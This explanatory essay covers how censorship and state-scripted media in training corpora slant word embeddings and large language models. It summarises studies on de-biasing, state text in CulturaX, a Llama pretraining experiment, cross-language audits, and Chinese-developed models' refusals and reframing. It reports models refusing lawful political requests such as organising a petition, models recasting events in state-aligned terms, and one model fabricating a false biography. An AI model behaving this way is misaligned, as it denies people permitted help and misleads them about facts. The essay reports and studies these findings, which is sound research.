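Another method finds the direction in which male and female words differ and removes it from words that should be neutral. If the first number in a two-number vector represented gender, this would change "nurse" from (3, 4) to (0, 4). But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite work by Gonen and Goldberg showing that words in real embeddings keep much the same neighbours after this correction. "Nurse" would still be close to other jobs that people associate with women, so a classifier could still pick up the stereotype even after the association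 score had improved.

All these methods require choosing a target. For occupations, researchers usually want "nurse" to be as close to "he" as to "she". That is also a value judgement, since most nurses are women, but it is clear what equal treatment would mean. Yang and Roberts doubt that the approach would work for attitudes toward democracy or surveillance. Placing "democracy" halfway between "stability" and "chaos" would be a political position, and so would copying its place in the Wikipedia embeddings. In the talk, Roberts said she was "not really sure what a de-biased political algorithm would look like".

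De-biasing also can't restore information that a corpus leaves out. If a dissident's name has no vector, there is nothing to move. If the name occurs only in a few hostile sentences, moving its vector toward positive words won't add facts about the person.

Dafoe proposed learning the bias from a smaller collection that contains both censored and uncensored text, and then subtracting it from a larger model. Researchers would not need to decide what "democracy" ought to mean, because the target would be the text before the censors acted. But like the Weibo comparison, this method would miss self-censorship. It is also not known whether a correction learned from social media posts would work on an encyclopedia.

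Corrections made when a model is used also have limits. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced politicians' names with plausible fictional ones, which made the models more consistent but did not remove the bias. This may help with names, but replacing "democracy" with an invented word would remove meaning that a classifier needs to interpret the headline. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several prompts meant to reduce social bias, and none worked consistently across models and tasks.

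### Would an open corpus be unbiased?

Yang and Roberts propose judging the corpus instead of the vectors, and say that no ideas should be excluded from it in advance. People can apply this standard without agreeing on the correct associations for "democracy", because it concerns how people may contribute and not what they conclude. By this standard, Baidu Baike's editing rules are objectionable because they exclude some ideas in advance.

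The standard is hard to apply to a finished corpus. A developer who downloads embeddings can see which words are present but not which pages nobody was allowed to write. Yang and Roberts tested for forbidden pages by trying to create them, but no one can do that with an old copy of a website or a collection of text from unknown sources. Accuracy tests won't reveal the omissions either, as TextCNN's results show. Developers would need a record of how the text was produced, including who could contribute and what the rules forbade.

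Taken literally, the standard would also rule out some common practices. For example, Feng and colleagues used a classifier to remove potentially hateful posts from their training text because they did not want to create hateful models. Someone who accepts that filter but rejects Baidu Baike's must explain why only the first is legitimate. They could plausibly point to whether the rule is public and whether it protects people from abuse or a government from criticism, but these grounds again require political judgement.

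Even a corpus that excludes nothing reflects the people who write it. According to Fast Company Middle East, Chinese Wikipedia had few references to the Hong Kong protests in 2014, when mainland editors were in the majority. That majority is hard to reconcile with the mainland's small share of edits a few years earlier, so the explanation may be too simple. Later disputes are clearer evidence. Pro-Beijing and pro-democracy editors fought over whether students at a rally were "protesters" or "rioters", and whether a state-backed news outlet was a reliable source. Nobody had excluded either view in advance, but the text a model would learn from depended on which group prevailed.

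A government can exploit this openness by adding text. In her talk, Roberts distinguished deleting or blocking material from "flooding", the coordinated addition of information by people working for the state. A rule against excluding ideas does not prevent flooding. A model trained on a corpus that includes every view could still learn mostly the government's view because the government had published more.

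## What later work shows about large language models and state influence

In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) extended their argument from encyclopedias to AI in general. They write that text shaped by censorship and propaganda reaches AI systems built in democracies, while data from democracies helps authoritarian governments build AI for repression. For example, a censorship program can learn to recognise dissident posts by training on examples from foreign platforms where people write them freely.

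In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that repression also degrades the censors' own AI, because people who fear punishment write less of what the AI needs to learn from. Yang tested this with Chinese censorship data and found that accuracy fell as repression rose, especially during political crises.

The most thorough evidence on AI built in democracies comes from *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang, Roberts and four colleagues combined six studies to trace state-controlled text from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper cites the 2021 encyclopedia study.

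### State text in training data

The researchers define state-coordinated media as news that the state scripts or curates. As examples, they used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents.

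The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. The measure is again cosine similarity, but each number in a document's vector now counts how often one sequence occurs. They set the threshold at 0.2. Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences, all occurring once, reach it if they have 20 in common, because 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs contained text copied from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95 percent.

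About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. The rate was close to this average for documents about soccer or the weather but reached 24 percent for documents naming certain leaders or institutions. State text therefore makes up a much larger share of the corpus's material on Chinese politics than of the corpus as a whole.

The matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's site by about 41 to 1, and those from all of Baidu's sites, including Baidu Baike, by 16 to 1. The Wikipedia ratio overstates the gap because it includes copies of state text on any site, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also counted copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. Encyclopedias are still a small part of such a corpus, so Baidu Baike's editing rules probably matter less to a model trained on it than to embeddings trained on Baidu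 Baike alone. But developers can give encyclopedias more weight. In the Pile, another common training dataset, Wikipedia's share of the documents is about as large as the share of state-coordinated text in Chinese CulturaX.

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified state media pages by web address in a different corpus and found that they made up 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The two results are compatible if most state text enters a corpus through copies on other sites.

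Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The training data probably included such text, but the test can't show how much or which sites it came from.

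### The pretraining experiment

State text in a corpus may not change a model's answers, so the researchers tested its effect on Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three copies further on different documents, a step called additional pretraining. One copy received scripted news articles, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and the third received general Chinese web pages.

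Every copy then received the same English training in how to answer questions. For 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of the original model, which had received only the English training. If the added documents had made no difference, a copy's answers would have been more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. For the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles, answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of documents also raised favourability, but by less.

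When asked "Is China an autocracy?", for example, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered that it was. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

The Llama experiment provides stronger causal evidence than a comparison of two encyclopedias, which couldn't separate censorship from the other differences between them. The researchers chose the documents and kept the starting model, the later training and the questions the same, so apart from randomness in training, only the documents can explain why the copies of the model answered differently. The matched news articles also help to separate the effect of scripting from that of training on more Chinese news about the same events.

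The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the state text after almost all its other data, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. A commercial model's training data would usually have such text mixed in with the rest, along with far more Chinese text to balance it. The 80 percent figure also measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

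The experiment also added text but removed none, so it tests the effect of propaganda but not of censorship in the usual sense, such as deleted posts and forbidden pages. Testing the effect of removal would require something like the Weibo comparison that Ding and Dafoe proposed.

### Audits of commercial models

In the experiment, state text affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should show the same gap. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, picked the more favourable one in each pair. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions, which was no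 different from guessing.

Human readers judged only GPT-3.5's answers. The researchers used a language model to judge answers from a wider set of models. It picked the Chinese-prompted answer 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The researchers found a similar gap with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

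The gap could have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China on average whatever the state publishes, and people who write in English may be less so. Because the audit compares the two languages with each other, it can't show which answer is fairer. Several models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. National pride alone wouldn't explain this, though hostile English-language coverage of Russia and North Korea might.

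In the last of the six studies, researchers looked for the same pattern in other countries. They chose 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live, so that one government's media policy would affect much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, both in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this correlation can't establish the cause. But the trend did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, which suggests that the models don't simply give more favourable answers about every government in these languages.

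The researchers tested the audited models between 2023 and early 2025, so the models were old by the time the paper appeared. They therefore repeated the analyses on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added models from DeepSeek and xAI. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the findings held, and show the cross-country pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Across the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. Every model was still more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the state-media phrases much more often than the old ones had.

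### Three routes of state influence

A government can affect a language model by removing text, by adding text, or by influencing how the developer builds the model. Censorship removes text, both directly and by making people afraid to write. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Deletions there therefore affect most of what a model could learn from in Chinese. Propaganda adds text, and the *Nature* paper mainly measures this. Baidu Baike's editing rules combine censorship and propaganda.

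A government that removes or adds text online can affect any developer who trains on the web, including those it has no power over. Regulation affects only developers under that government's authority, but it can control their models much more precisely. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to screen out illegal content. Public services must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had done so by November 2025. Developers anywhere can also choose to shape a model's politics when they train it how to answer.

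In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to separate direct control from the influence of training text. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, some based on Chinese Wikipedia pages that the authorities had blocked individually before 2015. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8 percent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also fabricated, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

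The Chinese models did somewhat better in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which suggests that gaps in Chinese text weren't the main reason. The Chinese models also refused far less often when the questions were less sensitive, so a general lack of ability can't explain the refusals. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important factor but say their comparison doesn't prove it. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals, ChatGLM, was the only one released before the rules took effect, but it also came out of academic research, which may be why it refused less.

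### Refusals and reframing

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how the location in a request affects whether models refuse it. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests when the activity was in China, 24.0 percent when it was in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent when the place was fictional. The models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising other people than those that only expressed an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which targeted collective action more than criticism.

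The experiment shows that the models treat China differently, but it doesn't show whether the cause is regulation, training text or the developers' own caution. Four American models also refused more requests about China, 22.9 percent compared with none for the foreign democracy. Their developers don't register models with the Chinese regulator, so something other than its rules must explain at least some of these refusals.

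Refusals are easy for a user to notice, but a model can also answer fluently while giving the government's account of events, which a count of refusals would miss. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine small open models politically sensitive pictures, along with text questions about some of the same subjects. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade. Such state-aligned framing appeared in 16.0 percent of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of responses to English ones. It was more common in Chinese for every model, including the two from outside China.

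Across four generations of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, state-aligned framing rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent, while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. Judged by refusals alone, the models would have seemed to be becoming more open. The generations also differed in size and design, so the trend doesn't show that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with reframing. All nine models tested were small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

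### False claims and favourable tone

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) is more reassuring. It reports that in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots were less likely than search engines to repeat the stories uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

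This doesn't contradict the *Nature* paper, because the two tests measure different things. A chatbot can check a false story against other sources and reject it. Favourable tone depends on which facts an answer includes and how it describes them. An answer about a leader that accurately listed ten years of economic growth and left out the arrests of critics would pass a test for falsehoods, but readers would find it more favourable than an answer that mentioned the arrests. Chatbots may therefore resist disinformation campaigns well and still carry a slant from their training text. Tone is also harder to correct, because people can agree that a story is false without agreeing on how favourable a fair answer should be.

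### What this means for the values of AI systems

A model can take on a state's political leanings without its developer intending it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English, though neither company has an obvious reason to want this. Developers try to set a model's values late in training, when they teach it how to respond to people. In the Llama experiment, every copy received the same later training in English, but the slant from the scripted articles remained in the Chinese answers. A developer who checks for political balance only in English could miss this kind of slant.

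States therefore gain a reason to publish with AI training data in mind. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, but they expect governments to do so in the future. State outlets are well placed to do this because they often publish for free, while many independent publishers charge readers or block the programs that collect text for AI. Li, Haider and colleagues found that among state and public media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The steep rise at the end of that period came mostly from independent public broadcasters leaving the crawls. State and public media together still supplied only about 0.2 percent of English pages.

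Chatbots that search the web can also retrieve state media while answering a question. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media, the models' answers about territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the articles were in English and written for foreigners.

BaiduWiki, which publishes AI-assisted translations of Baidu Baike in five languages, could also bring text written under Baidu Baike's rules into corpora that previously contained little of it. There is no evidence yet that it has affected any model.

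Developers have no simple remedy. Blocking state outlets by web address would miss most of the copied text. Removing every copy would require deciding which governments' text to exclude, which again raises the problem of defining an unbiased corpus. A company could hide the differences between its answers in different languages by translating every question into English first, but Chinese users would then get whatever slant the English text contains.
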